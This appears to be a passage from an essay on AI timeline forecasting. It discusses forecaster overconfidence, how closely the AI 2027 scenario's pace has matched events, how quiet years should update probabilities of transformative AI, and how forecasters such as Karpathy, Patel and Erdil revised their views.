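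Earlier records don't show a consistent bias either. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looked back at the 32 milestones in AI Impacts' 2016 survey and judged the experts' overall record "just right". Yet Planned Obsolescence found that progress in language models had surprised most experts in 2022 and 2023, so a record that is accurate on average can still include large errors on the few milestones that turn out to matter.

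A more consistent fault is overconfidence. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, Carlini (2025) asked readers for ranges that they were 90% sure would contain the answer. On one question, about AI's ranking in a programming contest, readers could have given a range as wide as 0 to 100, but their ranges were so narrow and so far apart that no answer could have fallen within more than half of them. The other questions showed the same pattern.

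Todd's scoring is also less conclusive than the number of forecasters suggests, because they all forecast the same 18 months, which happened to include an unusually fast stretch. If AI progress had slowed instead, most of them would have been too optimistic. The record is therefore stronger evidence for widening the ranges than for moving every forecast earlier.

### How close was AI 2027?

*AI 2027*, the April 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, made enough specific predictions for them to measure their own accuracy. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compared each quantity's rate of change with the scenario's. It put overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace and found most of the qualitative predictions on schedule. Lifland and Kokotajlo later revised the estimate to about 75%. By August the AI Futures Project gave a range of 70–90%,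 depending on which measures it included and how it averaged them.

In the scenario, AI fully automates coding around the start of 2027, about 21 months after publication. At 75% of the scenario's pace, this would take 28 months (21 divided by 0.75), until August 2027. At 90% the date would be March 2027, and at 70% it would be October 2027.

AI progress has been slower than in the scenario, though by less than many readers expected in 2025. The authors call their forecast of public attention to AI their largest predictive error. They have also lowered their estimates of how much AI was speeding up research when the scenario began. In the scenario, China merges its AI companies' work into one national effort by the middle of 2026, which has not happened.

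The authors' medians were later than 2027 from the start, so a pace below 100% doesn't mean that their probabilities were too high. Those medians have also moved both later and earlier. Kokotajlo's median for Automated Coder moved from late 2029 in December 2025 to November 2027 by August 2026. Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030 in the AI Futures Project's April update, and then to January 2030.

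The grading also covers only the less dramatic part of the scenario. Up to the end of 2026, the scenario mostly describes better coding agents, bigger data centres and growing revenue. In its account of 2027, automated research takes AI from coding to superintelligence within a year. Progress so far at 75% of the predicted pace is decent evidence about when coding will be automated, but little evidence about whether the jump to superintelligence will follow.

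Some predictions by company leaders can soon be checked. Anthropic predicted powerful AI by early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt expected that prediction to be clearly false by the middle of 2027. Greenblatt instead expected that by early 2027 AI could roughly double the speed of research engineering and, more often than not, complete tasks that would take an engineer new to them a full day.

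### What can a quiet year teach?

If 2026 ends without automated AI research, that won't show that Cotra's 10% forecast was wrong, because events with a 10% probability fail to happen nine times out of ten.

A year without transformative AI only slightly favours a forecaster who gives it a 1% chance of arriving each year over one who gives it 10%. The first forecaster gives such a year a probability of 99% and the second gives it 90%, so the evidence favours the first by a ratio of 1.1 to 1. A reader who had trusted them equally would then give the first a 52% chance of being right.

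Further quiet years multiply this ratio. The table shows how strongly they favour the 1% forecaster over various others, by illustrative calculation.

| The other forecaster's yearly probability | After one quiet year | After five quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.04 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 |
| 10% | 1.1 to 1 | 1.6 to 1 |
| 25% | 1.3 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| 50% | 2 to 1 | 30 to 1 |

If the yearly probability of transformative AI is 10%, there is a 59% chance that five years in a row will pass without it. It would take about 24 such years to favour a 1% forecast over a 10% forecast by 10 to 1, but if transformative AI arrived next year, that would favour the 10% forecast by the same ratio. Years without transformative AI therefore do little to settle a disagreement between forecasters who give 1% and 10%, but they quickly count against anyone who keeps giving 50%.

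The calculation leaves out everything else that happens during the year. The event has not happened so far in 2026, yet most forecasters now give 2027 a higher probability than they did in January, because they also saw AI improve at software and mathematics. The calculation also assumes that everyone would notice the event, but an outsider might easily miss the moment when a company could manage without its researchers. And if a government stopped AI development, a year without the event would not be evidence for or against forecasts that assume no slowdown.

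### Does beating the forecasts bring transformation closer?

When AI passes a milestone early, this supports short timelines only to the extent that people with long timelines expected it later, and often they didn't. In Epoch AI's review, forecasters who expected machines to do every task by 2030 predicted higher scores on benchmarks such as FrontierMath than those who didn't, but the two groups were about equally accurate overall. People can also agree on benchmark scores and disagree about what they mean. The review gives the example of Lifland, who expected AGI around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who argued that it was several more decades away. Erdil mainly doubted how closely benchmarks track real progress, and high scores do little to resolve that doubt.

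A commenter on the forum copy of Greenblatt's post went further and gave a *lower* chance of AI soon improving itself. Because AIs now do very hard work while failing at some simple things, the commenter thought they more likely rely on an enormous number of narrow tricks than on the general, flexible understanding that people usually need for such work. The argument is weaker after the autumn's results in mathematics, where AI produced constructions that specialists had not thought of. It still has some force for research judgement, where there is little evidence of improvement.

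How much weight a surprise should get depends on how much of it carries over from the benchmark to the milestone. In the earlier example, the threshold is about 10 doublings away, with a standard deviation of 4, and AI advances 1.5 doublings a year, so the chance of reaching the threshold within four years is 15%. Suppose AI then passes its test milestones 40% faster than expected.

| How much of the speed-up carries over | Doublings per year | Chance within four years |
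|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 15% |
| Half | 1.8 | 24% |
| All | 2.1 | 34% |

Adjusting for the whole surprise would more than double the forecast, while a forecaster who thinks the surprise applies only to easily specified tasks would leave the forecast unchanged. Cotra is reluctant to raise her numbers mechanically, which puts her somewhere between these positions. That seems right, since the tasks were chosen partly because they were easy to specify.

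Revenue is better evidence of AI's usefulness than benchmark scores are, because customers pay only for what they find useful. Forecasters have also underestimated revenue more consistently than any other measure. But companies can earn a great deal from AI that helps people work, so even $100 billion a year is stronger evidence that AI is useful than that it can work without people.

### Who has changed their mind?

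In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and thought they needed another decade. Two months later he described them as a powerful alien tool that was transforming programming. The same shift surprised Wiblin, who had just finished a video about why experts' timelines were getting longer. Wiblin thought models had become reliable enough at each step to finish long tasks, without visible progress on the obstacles people had blamed, such as AI's inability to keep learning on the job. The ECI had risen at a steady rate since September 2024, through both the gloom and the excitement, so forecasters should be wary of changing their estimates with the mood.

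The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel took longer to change his view. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) was "moderately bearish in the short term". Companies were spending heavily to train AI in particular skills, such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. He thought this made little sense if AI would soon be able to learn such skills on the job, as people do. Earlier in 2026, he would still have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

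By 13 November 2026, Patel's view had changed considerably. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics. Whether progress on checkable problems carries over to open-ended research is still disputed, so Patel's change partly reflects a judgement that the surprisingly fast progress in mathematics will extend to such research.

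Erdil still expects a longer wait. In a debate on 27 November, published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation, but also about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI better than any human expert. Spread over the roughly two years until then, that is about 10% a year. In January, Cotra gave 10% to a much easier milestone, the near-full automation of AI research, and some of her colleagues found that a bit high.

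The AI Futures Project's forecasters moved the other way, and their August medians are now out of date. In November, after METR's investigation of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues raised their probability of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 to 35–65%, assuming that nobody deliberately slows AI down. That is far above Erdil's figure. If 2027 ends without such AI and without a deliberate slowdown, that outcome will have been 1.4 to 2.6 times as likely under Erdil's estimate of about 10% for that year as under the November range.
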